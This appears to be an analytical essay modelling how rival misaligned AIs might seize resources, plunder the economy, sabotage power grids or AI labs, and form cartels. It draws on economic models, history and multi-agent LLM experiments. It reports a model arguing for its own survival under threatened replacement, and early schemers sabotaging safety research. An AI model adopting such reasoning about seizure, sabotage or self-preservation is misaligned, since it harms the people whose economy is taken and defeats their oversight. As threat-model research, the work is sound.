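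Fast reactions could also deter an AI from seizing resources. Suppose that when one of six AIs starts to seize them, each of the other five notices in time to grab 10. The first AI then gets only 50, while holding back is worth about 106. AIs that watched each other closely might therefore have less to fear from one another than AIs that stole in secret.

### A run on the economy

The 10% chance in the example was an arbitrary assumption. In practice, whether a rival seizes everything depends on what it expects the others to do. Similarly, a sound bank can fail because depositors expect each other to withdraw their money, and each wants to be near the front of the queue.

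If all six AIs are sure that nobody will seize anything, next year's take is worth 0.99 of this year's, so they all hold back, as each expected. But if each expects the others to seize everything next year, holding back brings in only this year's 40, while seizing now would bring in 100. They all rush to seize first and end up with about 17 each. An AI that held back alone during the rush would have nothing left to collect. Mutual restraint and mutual seizure are therefore both stable.

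Mutual restraint is possible with any number of AIs, but it takes much less fear to start a run when there are many. With two AIs, each holds back unless it thinks there is more than a 39% chance a year that the other will seize everything. With six, a 10% chance a year for each rival is enough to start a run, and with 101, 0.5% is enough.

The AI with the least time left could lead the others to abandon restraint too. If one AI expects its developer to shut it down next month, it has little reason to leave anything behind. The others may plan to stay for centuries, but if they know about the shutdown, they have to take what they can before that AI does.

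Banks sometimes stop a run by limiting withdrawals. Limits on how quickly anyone can move money or redirect computing power might similarly stop AIs from rushing to seize resources, because they reduce what an AI can get by acting first.

### Would a digital mind be patient?

Thompson expects AIs to be patient because backups let them last longer, but an AI that can last a long time may not care about the distant future. If its goal is to finish today's task, it may give no weight to next month. Even an AI that does care about the distant future has a stake in people's output only while it can collect a share of it.

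Recently, the most capable AI models have been overtaken quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none for longer than 98 days. Some of these changes of leader were within the margin of error, so counting only the clear ones would make the leads somewhat longer.

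A model can still collect gains after losing first place, but retirement might stop it. This table combines Epoch AI's release dates with the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI. The dates are for the services through which Anthropic and OpenAI sell software developers access to their models.

| Model | Released | Retirement date | Time in service |
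|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | November 2024 | January 2027 | 26 months |

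A model can lose its largest group of users much sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, but kept selling it to developers.

Suppose a misaligned AI expected to last fourteen months on average, with the same risk of being replaced at every moment. It would have about a 42% chance of still collecting after a year. In the first example, holding back requires that chance to be at least 60%, so this AI would seize everything even if it had no rivals.

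These figures describe models that companies control. A misaligned AI that had copied itself onto hijacked computers wouldn't be retired on a company's schedule. It would still have to compete with stronger newcomers, though it might survive for years in places they ignored. The retirement dates are therefore most relevant to an AI that takes from people through its assigned job, for instance by inflating the bills it handles.

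Competition between developers probably shortens the time each AI model stays in use. Anthropic retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and a company without competitors would have less need to release models so often.

### Is a stored copy enough?

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. So Thompson is right that a model can still exist after it is retired. But it collects nothing while it is in storage, and if somebody restarted it ten years later, other AIs would probably have taken over whatever it used to exploit.

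Some models remain available after retirement. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company has made no similar commitment for future models.

A promise to preserve an AI's weights could matter more to an AI that wants to go on existing than to one that wants resources. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival in fictional tests in which it faced replacement. It preferred ethical means, but it behaved in misaligned ways to avoid shutdown when the test left it no other option. Promising to keep its weights might remove some of its reason to do so. The same promise would do nothing for an AI that wants to make paperclips, because it needs either itself or another paperclip maker to be running.

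### Does it matter who comes next?

An AI that cares only about its own future loses everything when a successor takes over, but an AI that wants paperclips, whoever makes them, is no worse off if the successor wants them too. If successors inherit everything it could reach, the AI with a 42% chance of lasting the year will hold back from plundering as long as each successor has at least about a one-in-three chance of sharing its goal.

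It isn't clear that an AI could count on its successor sharing its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that many different goals are consistent with doing well in training, so two misaligned models may well have different ones. Developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between generations. An AI might try to give its successor its own goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developer, working openly, has already failed to give the AI the goals it intended. The AI also may not know exactly what it values. A successor with different goals might still reward it for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance.

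Rivalry between AI companies makes a leading model less likely to have a friendly successor. The next leader may come from a competitor, as happened when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas if one company built all the leading models, they would at least share a developer.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 was especially likely to argue for its survival when its replacement didn't share its values. This is what one would expect from an AI that cared about its successor's goals, but the evidence is weak because the scenarios were fictional and didn't involve plunder.

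### Counting down to self-sufficiency

Suppose the AIs all know that in exactly ten years they will become self-sufficient and so lose their stake in human output. As before, holding back yields 40 a year and seizing everything yields 100, and these totals are shared among however many AIs there are.

A lone AI would collect 40 a year for nine years and seize everything in the tenth. It has no reason to hurry, because nobody else can take the prize.

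Two AIs would plunder people now, even though they would need them for another ten years. In the tenth year, both seize what they can and get 50 each. In the ninth, each can collect 20 and wait for its 50, or seize first and get 100. Seizing first is better, so both try it in the ninth year. That gives them the same reason to seize first in the eighth year, and so on back to the first. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. The AIs would wait only if a year of restraint brought the two of them combined about as much as seizing everything would, or if each doubted that the other would follow the reasoning all the way back to the first year.

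An uncertain date weakens restraint much less, because the AIs never know that this year is the last. A 50% chance of self-sufficiency within ten years, slightly lower than Cotra's forecast, is equivalent to about 7% a year if the risk is constant. Lee's forecast is equivalent to about half a percent a year. A lone AI would easily hold back at either rate. In the first example with five AIs, the 7% risk would lower *δ*(1 − *q*) from 0.65 to 0.61, just above the 0.6 that restraint requires, so a slightly higher risk would lead all five to seize.

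Assuming a constant risk is probably too optimistic, though. The AIs could count robots and chip factories, so they could predict the date of self-sufficiency more accurately as it approached, and restraint might break down over the last few years. They also may not all become self-sufficient at the same time. The first to do so would lose its reason for restraint, so the others would have to worry about that date rather than their own. Having more AIs could therefore end restraint earlier, unless they all depended on the same factories.

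Retirement notices also create known end dates. To give customers time to move their software, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But a misaligned model that could read the notice would know how long it had left, and so would its rivals. Short tenures would also make it harder for AIs to form a cartel, because a cartel needs members who value future gains.

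### Could an AI with little time prefer a deal?

An AI that will soon be obsolete might gain more by selling its cooperation to people than by attempting a seizure that would probably fail. Redwood Research makes this argument about early schemers, which are AIs that secretly undermine safety work but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. In its example, a company deploys such a model in March 2028 and a more capable one, which eventually takes over, in December. The first model sabotages some safety research but never attempts a takeover, and nobody learns that it was misaligned.

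Redwood Research proposes paying the first model to reveal that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it knows about. The money would go to a foundation that represents the model's interests, with most of it held back until people can check whether the model kept its side of the deal. This offer suits a patient AI that expects to be replaced soon. Such an AI might plunder the economy while it still can, but it might instead wait decades for a payment that doesn't depend on its staying in service.

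*A very simple model of AI dealmaking*, a LessWrong post, describes an AI that wants tungsten cubes and must choose between cooperating with people and rebelling. If it cooperates, it gets cubes only if people judge that it complied, keep their promise and succeed in making the cubes. If it rebels, it gets cubes by winning, or by losing without people noticing that it rebelled.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 50% chance people keep their promise. They wrongly accuse a cooperative AI 10% of the time and catch a failed rebel 90% of the time, and a successful rebel always gets its cubes. If a rebellion has a 5% chance of success, the AI cooperates as long as people who keep their promise have at least a 12% chance of delivering the cubes. If a rebellion has a 30% chance of success, that minimum rises to 72%, so the argument works best for AIs that are too weak to have much chance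 of winning.

Rivals don't necessarily make a deal with humans less attractive to an AI. In the LessWrong model, the AI gets nothing if both it and the humans lose power, for instance to a stronger AI. If that is equally likely whether the AI cooperates or rebels, both options lose the same proportion of their value, so its choice stays the same. A deal becomes more attractive if cooperating helps people stop the stronger AI, which is the kind of help Redwood Research wants to buy. But if the AI can only avoid losing to a rival by striking first, a deal becomes less attractive.

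How much an AI would have to be offered also depends on its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A fairly small offer could be enough for such an AI. A paperclip maker that valued every paperclip equally would take the gamble. It might still accept a deal if its chances of winning were poor enough, but if it had a 1% chance of winning everything and thought people were only 50% likely to keep their promises, it would want to be promised about 2% of everything.

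The hardest part may be getting the AI to believe the offer. AIs can't enforce contracts in court, and developers sometimes train them on invented facts, so an AI has good reason to suspect a trick. A larger offer would make up for some of the doubt, but an implausibly large one would look even more like a trick. The AI could also expose itself as misaligned just by negotiating. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, another LessWrong post, suggests telling aligned AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that negotiating doesn't reveal which AIs are misaligned. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts don't agree on what a deal would look like or whether the idea is worth considering.

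These proposals mostly compare a deal with an attempt to take over, which an early AI would probably lose. Stealing from company accounts is much easier. An AI with a month left might have almost no chance of controlling the future but a good chance of emptying a few thousand accounts. It might also accept the deal and steal anyway, if it thought nobody would find out before the foundation paid.

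## What is lost if AIs fight over the economy, and could one of them police the rest?

The harms discussed so far come from rival AIs taking too much from people or taking it too soon. The AIs may also spend part of what they take on fighting each other, which is a separate loss.

Suppose only one AI at a time can collect from the economy, and it takes half of output, like the lone AI in the toy model. It collects 0.25 and people keep 0.25. Several equally strong AIs fight for this position, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on the fight. With *n* AIs, each does best by spending (*n* − 1)/*n*² of what the winner collects. Two AIs together spend half of that amount, and ten spend 90%. People still keep 0.25, because only the winner takes from their output. They keep only 0.11 when two AIs take from them at the same time.

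So fighting can ruin the AIs without leaving people worse off, as long as the AIs fight with resources they would otherwise have kept for themselves. People lose too if the AIs fight with electricity and chips that hospitals or factories would have used, or if the fighting knocks out power lines.

### Peasants, bandits and lords

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models a world where everyone who fights could have farmed instead. It starts in anarchy, where each person chooses to be a peasant or a bandit. Peasants divide their time between growing crops and guarding them. In the simplest case, a peasant who spends a fraction *x* of his time guarding grows 1 − *x* and saves a share *x* of it from bandits. He keeps *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when he guards half the time. He then grows 0.5, keeps 0.25 and loses 0.25 to bandits.

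People switch occupations until peasants and bandits earn the same, which happens when half of them are bandits. Output is then a quarter of what it would be if everyone could farm in peace. Half of the potential output is lost because bandits don't farm, and another quarter because peasants stand guard.

Now suppose a single lord hires guards, who protect crops more efficiently than peasants can. With one guard for every four peasants, banditry is no longer worthwhile. Ignoring the elite troops who supervise the guards, 80% of people now farm and output rises to 0.40. But the guards also collect tribute, and if the lord is as good at taking crops as the bandits were, peasants still spend half their time protecting what they grow. Each peasant keeps 0.25, as before. The lord takes the rest and has 0.15 left after paying the guards.

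A lord's profit attracts competitors. Each lord has to hire warriors to defend his land and perhaps take some from his neighbours, and new lords keep appearing until being a lord pays little better than farming.

| Who is in charge | Share of people farming | Output | What each peasant keeps | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Bandits |
| One lord | 80% | 0.40 | 0.25 | Guards |
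| Many competing lords | About 50% | About 0.25 | 0.25 | Guards, warriors, lords and their elite troops |

The competing lords use up the whole gain from ending banditry, though peasants weren't getting that gain anyway. Konrad and Skaperdas also find that when extra warriors win more land, lords hire more of them and fewer people farm.

AIs could copy themselves instead of turning farmers into warriors, but their fights might still use a lot of resources. In the contest at the start of this section, the resources each AI uses depend on the value of the prize, so if each attack took half as many, the AIs would launch twice as many attacks. People's losses would depend on how much of the computing power and electricity for these attacks came out of the human economy.

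### Customers or turf

Thompson's rival AIs compete for people who can move. Konrad and Skaperdas argue that for most of history rulers competed for land instead. Serfs couldn't leave the land and free peasants had few places to go, so whoever won the land got the people on it.

In both kinds of competition, a ruler gives up some revenue to gain more subjects. Suppose he collects 100 in tribute and is willing to spend 20 to expand. If peasants can move, he cuts the tribute to 80 and they keep the other 20. If they can't move, he spends the 20 on warriors. Promising the neighbour's peasants a lower tribute wouldn't help, because they would have no reason to believe him.

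Competition for turf can even leave output below its level in anarchy, but only if lords are better than bandits at taking crops. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, a peasant who guards half the time saves half his crop from bandits but only a quarter of it from a lord. Under a lord, peasants therefore guard for two thirds of their time and keep about 0.15. A single lord still raises output to 0.30, unless he needs elite troops amounting to more than a sixth of the population. If lords compete until they get no more than peasants, everyone gets about 0.15, so total output is also about 0.15.

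AIs could compete in both ways at once. They might undercut each other to win the business of a company that can choose its AI supplier, and fight over a power station, which can't be moved. In such a fight they would probably resemble the more efficient lords, because people could hide so little from them.

Konrad and Skaperdas find that peasants do best when they organise their own defence, but they couldn't find a case in which a self-governing group survives among competing lords. Each member is tempted to leave the guarding to others, so groups have to stay small, and a small group lacks the resources to keep out both bandits and armies. This result is a little too pessimistic for the present, because modern governments can make everyone pay for defence, and Konrad and Skaperdas say their model leaves out the institutions of modern democracy. A company defending its network alone against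 several AIs would be closer to their small group.

### How bad must the thieves be before a king helps?

Grossman compares anarchy with rule by a king and gets a harsher result for producers. In his model, *θ* measures how good predators are at taking things. Under anarchy there are *θ* predators for every producer, and output is 1/(1 + *θ*)² of its potential. When *θ* = 1, this matches the anarchy in Konrad and Skaperdas' simplest case.

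Producers guard too little when each decides alone, because somebody who gives up banditry stops being a threat to everyone. A king can force them all to pay for enough guarding to make banditry pointless. He also taxes them for the benefit of a ruling elite. Grossman's equations give these results:

| Predators per producer in anarchy | Output in anarchy (and what each person gets) | Output under a king | What each producer keeps under a king | What the elite gets |
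|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The king raises output if there would otherwise be more than about 0.6 predators per producer. Producers are better off with him only if there would otherwise be more than about three, meaning three quarters of the population would be predators. Between those two ratios, he raises the country's output but leaves producers with less.

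Even the favorable result in the last row may not carry over to AI. The king holds back only because people he taxes too heavily can become bandits. If banditry is nearly hopeless, his tax rate approaches 100%. People under a dominant AI probably couldn't make a living by robbing it, so they would need some other way to limit its take, such as going offline or producing less. Grossman admits that real producers have options that his model omits, including leisure, untaxed work and deposing the king.

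He also explains why people might accept a king they would be better off without. A society with a state can usually conquer one without, so each society does best to form a state whatever the others do. If states did nothing but fight, the average person would be worse off than in a world without states. Countries might feel similar pressure to let a powerful AI guard their networks once their neighbours had done so.

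### When would a dominant AI guard the economy?

Rivals of very unequal strength waste less on fighting. If a dollar of one AI's effort counts for as much as nine dollars of the other's, each spends 9% of the value of the prize they are fighting over, compared with 25% when they are evenly matched. The weaker AI has too little chance of winning to try hard, so the stronger one doesn't need to either.

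The stronger AI might also suppress smaller raiders, as Feng Yu-hsiang suppressed White Wolf. By Olson's reciprocal rule, whether it does depends on the share it takes. Suppose raiders cost the economy $100 million a year, counting both what they steal and what people stop producing because of them, and stopping them costs $30 million. An AI that takes 40% of whatever the raiders leave would recover $40 million, so it would stop them. An AI that takes 20% would recover only $20 million, so it would leave them alone.

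But once the raiders are gone, the guard has a reason to take more itself. In the toy model, suppose raiders with limited access together take 20% of output, and the large AIs take this into account when choosing their shares.

| Large AIs | Raiders | Total take | Each large AI collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Active | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One | Gone | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two | Active | 73% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
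| Two | Gone | 67% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Getting rid of the raiders is worth 0.09 to a single large AI, slightly more than the 0.08 they were stealing, because people also produce more. People gain 0.09 too, even though the AI raises its own take from 40% to 50%. In effect, half of what the raiders used to take now goes to the large AI.

With two large AIs, each gains only 0.04 from policing. If policing cost 0.06, a single dominant AI would do it, but neither of the two would do it alone, even though their combined gain would be 0.08. So inequality among AIs could help people, provided the largest has a big enough share of the economy to gain more from stopping the raiders than it spends.

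People might lose more to an AI that polices the others than the table suggests. To catch raiders, it would have to read accounts, messages and network traffic, and the same access would help it take more. Suppose good security had limited the large AI to 30% while the raiders took 20%, for a total of 50%. If people give the large AI full access to remove the raiders, and it then takes 50% by itself, they are no better off. They also now face one AI that can see everything instead of several with limited access.

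The large AI could also let the raiders continue in return for a share of what they steal. Moselle and Polak find that a state that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad for output and welfare. The result is less clear in the toy model. If the raiders hand over half of what they steal, the large AI does best by taking 35% itself, and collects about 0.20 in total without policing anyone. It would then remove the raiders only if that cost less than about 0.05, rather than 0.09. People would keep 0.20 under the deal, compared with 0.25 if there were no raiders and 0.16 if the AI neither policed the raiders nor took a share. The deal therefore harms people only if the AI would otherwise have policed the raiders.

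### Could it control its own enforcers?

An AI that wanted to police a whole economy would need many helpers, and it might have trouble controlling them. Gans (2017, revised 2018) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that this problem could keep an AI from seizing power at all.

Gans imagines a jungle in which the strong can take everything from the weak without losing anything themselves. An AI that makes paperclips starts out weak and wants to be stronger. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. That helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take all its resources for a different purpose, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does switch on helpers that do research, because they can't seize anything. It then has to trade for what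 it needs, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

The paperclip AI might try giving the helper the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain it had done enough, so it might keep gathering power. He accepts that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself without changing its goals, and he leaves open whether it can.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers Gans's assumptions too strong but reaches a similar conclusion without them. Training rewards any goal that correlates with the intended one, so an AI that retrained itself could end up with goals it doesn't want now. Even an exact copy could be a competitor if each copy cares only about the paperclips it makes itself. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav (2025) use the title phrase for the problem an AI has to solve before it can safely build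 a more capable successor.

If Gans and Salib are right, an AI may be equally reluctant to plunder the world and to build a police force. A dominant AI would be both most useful to people as a guard and most dangerous to them if it could control its enforcers.

Rivals give an AI more reason to build a powerful enforcer that might turn on it. Suppose an AI has resources worth 100. An enforcer would raise this to 120, but there is a 30% chance that it would turn on the AI and take everything. With the enforcer, the AI would have 84 on average, which is less than the 100 it already has, so an AI without rivals doesn't build one. Now suppose there is a rival that has a 40% chance of seizing everything from an AI without an enforcer, and no chance against an AI that has one. Without an enforcer, the AI would now have only 60 on average, so it builds one despite the risk.

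Salib recognises that an arms race could push AIs into improvements none of them wants. He thinks they might avoid such a race more easily than people do, because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code. But inspection would help only if they could understand the code, which he says may be difficult. He also points out that people will probably keep creating more capable systems whether or not the existing ones want them to.

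### The first AI that stops needing people

The lords and kings in these models always need somebody to tax, but a self-sufficient AI doesn't. An AI that becomes self-sufficient before its rivals may gain from ruining an economy they still depend on.

Suppose one AI runs its own mines, factories and power stations, while its rival still relies on people for all of these. They compete for land and minerals worth 1,000, and each gets a share in proportion to its strength. Both start with a strength of 50, so each expects 500. If the first AI wrecks the power grid and its rival's strength falls to 10, the first gets 833. Even if it loses 100 that it was still taking from people, it gains 233 overall.

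Rivalry adds a danger separate from overuse, because the first AI to become self-sufficient might destroy the human economy to deny it to its rivals. A lone self-sufficient AI would have no such motive. It might still take people's land and electricity for its own use, which could be just as deadly, but it would gain nothing simply from causing a blackout.

But sabotage isn't always the AI's best move. If it could seize the grid and cut off its rival's power, it would weaken the rival and still keep the 100, so it would have most reason to destroy things it couldn't hold. Its rival might also strike back. In the example, a 30% chance of losing everything in retaliation would lower the value of sabotage to 583, less than the 600 the AI gets by leaving the grid alone.

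The AIs that still depended on people would have a strong reason to protect them. For a while, these AIs and people would both want to keep the power on and stop the leading AI from getting too far ahead. But the surest way to stop it might be to attack its factories before they were finished. At that stage it would still share suppliers, power lines and perhaps chip plants with everyone else, so the attack could destroy the economy the other AIs were trying to preserve.

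Salib describes a milder kind of sabotage, in which existing AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware to stop people from building better models. The AIs would fear those models for the same reasons people do, and also because they would expect developers to stop running obsolete systems. Salib thinks this could save people from superintelligence. That is plausible if the damage stays inside AI laboratories, but much less so if the easiest way to delay a competitor is to cut the electricity or close a chip factory.

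The danger from the first self-sufficient AI also depends on how far ahead it is. If its rivals were only a few weeks behind, wrecking the human grid would barely slow them down, because they would soon have their own power stations. It would gain far more from wrecking the grid if it were several years ahead.

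## Could rival AIs agree to limit what they take?

In the toy model, ten AIs that draw on the same output together collect only a third of what a lone AI would. All ten would be richer if they agreed to take only half of output between them, as a lone AI would. But no court would enforce the agreement, so it can last only if each AI expects to lose by cheating.

### How patient would the members have to be?

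Suppose the one-period model repeats every year. In a cartel of *n* AIs, each takes 1/(2*n*) of output and collects 1/(4*n*). An AI that cheats does best by taking half of what the others leave, and collects (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²) that year. The others then abandon the cartel permanently, and from the next year each AI collects 1/(*n* + 1)², as it would without an agreement.

A cheat therefore gets one good year and a lower income ever after. An AI will keep to the agreement if its discount factor is at least:

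(*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

| Number of AIs | Each collects in the cartel | A cheat collects, for one year | Each collects after the collapse | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.75 |

Cheating raises a member's income by an eighth in a cartel of two AIs, but triples it in a cartel of ten, where the cheating member takes 27.5% of output instead of 5%. Each member also loses more income when a larger cartel collapses, but not enough to offset the larger gain from cheating.

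A patient AI would easily pass all three thresholds if it were sure it would survive. An AI that a newer system may replace has to multiply its discount factor by its chance of surviving each year. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 60% chance of survival, the result is 0.59, which is high enough to sustain a cartel of two or three AIs but not four or five.

The choice of a year is arbitrary. The relevant period is how long the others need to notice cheating and respond. If these same AIs could do that within a month, the figure for each month would be about 0.96, and as many as 88 of them could sustain a cartel. If cheating stayed hidden for two years, not even two could. Fast monitoring could therefore make up for short tenure and a large number of AIs. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that automated pricing has already moved competition between online sellers to machine speed, with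 monitoring and retaliation feeding into each other.

But thefts are harder to observe than prices, which are public. OpenAI needed three months and an audit to discover that its own model had spent tokens from someone else's wallet. AIs could also watch for falls in output, but those can have other causes. In a cartel of five, if one member took 12% of output instead of 10%, output would fall by 4% and that member would still collect 15% more. A recession could cause the same fall. If the members treated every such fall as cheating, the first recession would end the cartel, but if they ignored small falls, each could cheat a little.

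A harsher threat would work on less patient AIs. If cheating led to the toy model's worse equilibrium, in which every AI tries to take everything, five AIs would need a discount factor of only 0.44, and up to seven could sustain a cartel at 0.59. The cartel would be more stable, but a single false alarm could ruin people completely. AIs that still needed human output also probably wouldn't carry out the threat, since they would all gain by making a new agreement.

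### What have human users of a commons needed?

Real herdsmen often agree on rules for sharing a pasture, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who ruin theirs because they never agree on any. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and canals for generations. In Törbel, Switzerland, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter. Fishers at Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot had a strong reason to object if he found someone else there.

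Ostrom identified several conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. AIs might meet some of them better than villagers did, and others much worse:

| Condition | What could help AIs meet it | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Only a few AIs may be capable of taking much | New models keep arriving, and one AI can pose as many |
| Users monitor each other | AIs can check accounts and logs in seconds | AIs that hide thefts from people also hide them from each other |
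| Penalties start small | AIs can work out how much a cheat gained | Nobody neutral can collect a fine |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | AIs can exchange long arguments quickly | They may have no judge that they all trust |
| The authorities let users make their own rules | An AI might control a government | Other governments would try to break up the cartel |

Small penalties would help an agreement survive false alarms. In the irrigation systems around Valencia, a farmer who took water out of turn during a drought usually paid a modest fine and stayed in the system. A cartel of AIs could similarly respond to a suspicious fall in output with a month of heavier taking, then return to the agreement. This would deter large thefts less than ending the agreement permanently would.

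Unstable identity may be harder to deal with. If each member of a cartel gets an equal share, an AI can gain by splitting into ten copies that claim to be independent. Törbel's rule avoided this by tying a household's share to its winter hay, which was not easy to fake. AIs might tie shares to the computing power each one controls, but they would need a way to measure it.

Unlike villagers, an AI may also be able to let the others read its code, including a rule to keep to the agreement as long as they do. Salib's doubt about arms races applies here too, since the others might not understand what they read. They would also have to be sure that the program they inspected was the one taking resources, because an AI could show them a program with the rule and run one without it elsewhere.

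### Dividing the territory

Rivals don't have to agree on shares if they can agree on separate territories. European governments did this in Africa. Fourteen powers met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, with no African ruler present, and mostly agreed on rules for new claims along the coast. A government had to announce each claim to the others and establish some actual authority there. Pairs of governments later settled most of the borders by treaty. When British and French forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, France withdrew. By 1914 Europeans ruled about nine tenths of the continent, and the great powers had not gone to war with each other over it.

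The treaties replaced overlapping claims with exclusive ones, but this often didn't prevent plunder in the Congo basin, even though Olson's argument implies that exclusive control gives a government a reason to look after its territory. Leopold plundered his territory despite having exclusive possession of it. In 1899 France divided much of its own Congo territory among about forty companies, giving each a thirty-year monopoly in its area, and some of them also took hostages to make villagers collect rubber. The Berlin powers had also promised free trade in the Congo basin, but Leopold's monopolies broke that promise, and for years the other governments did little about it. They cared much more about keeping their borders than about enforcing promises on how each would behave inside them.

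The agreement also made conquest faster, because others could challenge a power's hold on land it had claimed but not occupied. It left Africans with fewer rival powers to play off against each other. Ethiopia, which stayed independent, had bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy, before it defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

AIs could divide countries, industries or companies in the same way. This seems most feasible for mines, power stations and governments, where everyone can see who is in control. AIs that relied on fraud would have more trouble telling whether a rival had broken the agreement, because a program hidden on a company's servers is harder to notice than a fort.

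### What would a cartel mean for people?

If five AIs with overlapping claims formed a cartel, their total take would fall from 83% to 50%, and people would keep 0.25 instead of 0.03. The cartel would also pay for repairs that no member would fund alone.

An agreement between rival AIs would hurt people who could otherwise have moved from one AI to another. The AIs would stop competing to attract people by taking less from them, and might agree not to accept anyone who had fled from another AI in the agreement. It would also hurt people who hold back goods until an AI pays for them, because they would face a single buyer instead of several.

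A cartel might also be better than AIs acting separately at keeping people weak, because its members could share the work and punish any member that sold people information about the others.

This makes the usual remedy for cartels risky. Competition authorities often break up price-fixing by letting the first company that confesses avoid a fine. If people used this method on a cartel of AIs and the AIs kept their access, the AIs could return to open taking, which is far worse for people. Breaking the cartel would make sense if the confession helped people shut the members out, or if people could then choose between them.

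### How AI agents have treated a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents the first widely used test, a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents run by the same language model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Together, the agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. Two other versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

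Most of the fifteen models never kept the resource going for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47%. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents not working out how their catches would affect the group later. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%.

In another experiment, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to establish a norm. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch roughly halved. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

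In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models that reason for longer did not do better, as they should have if poor foresight was the problem. In each of fifteen rounds, seven agents got 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members split it equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each does best by contributing nothing. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, where a punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

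| AI model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the older kind, but the comparison doesn't show that more reasoning always makes agents more selfish, because o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder. It also earned less. At high effort, its agents averaged 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 they could have had if nobody had contributed. They also used punishment more, relative to rewards, than any other model in the test, which may explain the low earnings. A cartel that has to punish often could lose much of its gains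 in the same way.

### Larger groups and mixed developers

The number of players had a large effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote hundreds of strategies for several games, sometimes told to be selfish and sometimes told to serve the group. In the game closest to the fish war, players choose light or heavy extraction in each of twenty rounds, and a single round of heavy extraction by everyone destroys the resource. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned other users more.

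Groups of four players achieved 91% of the best possible total payoff, on a scale where the worst possible total is zero, while groups of 64 achieved 15%. With small groups, 56% of users chose the cooperative instruction, compared with 19% with large ones. Groups made up only of cooperators do so well that others copy them, but such groups sometimes form with four players and almost never with 64. Even when 64 of the Google model's cooperative strategies played together, they reached only about half of the best result.

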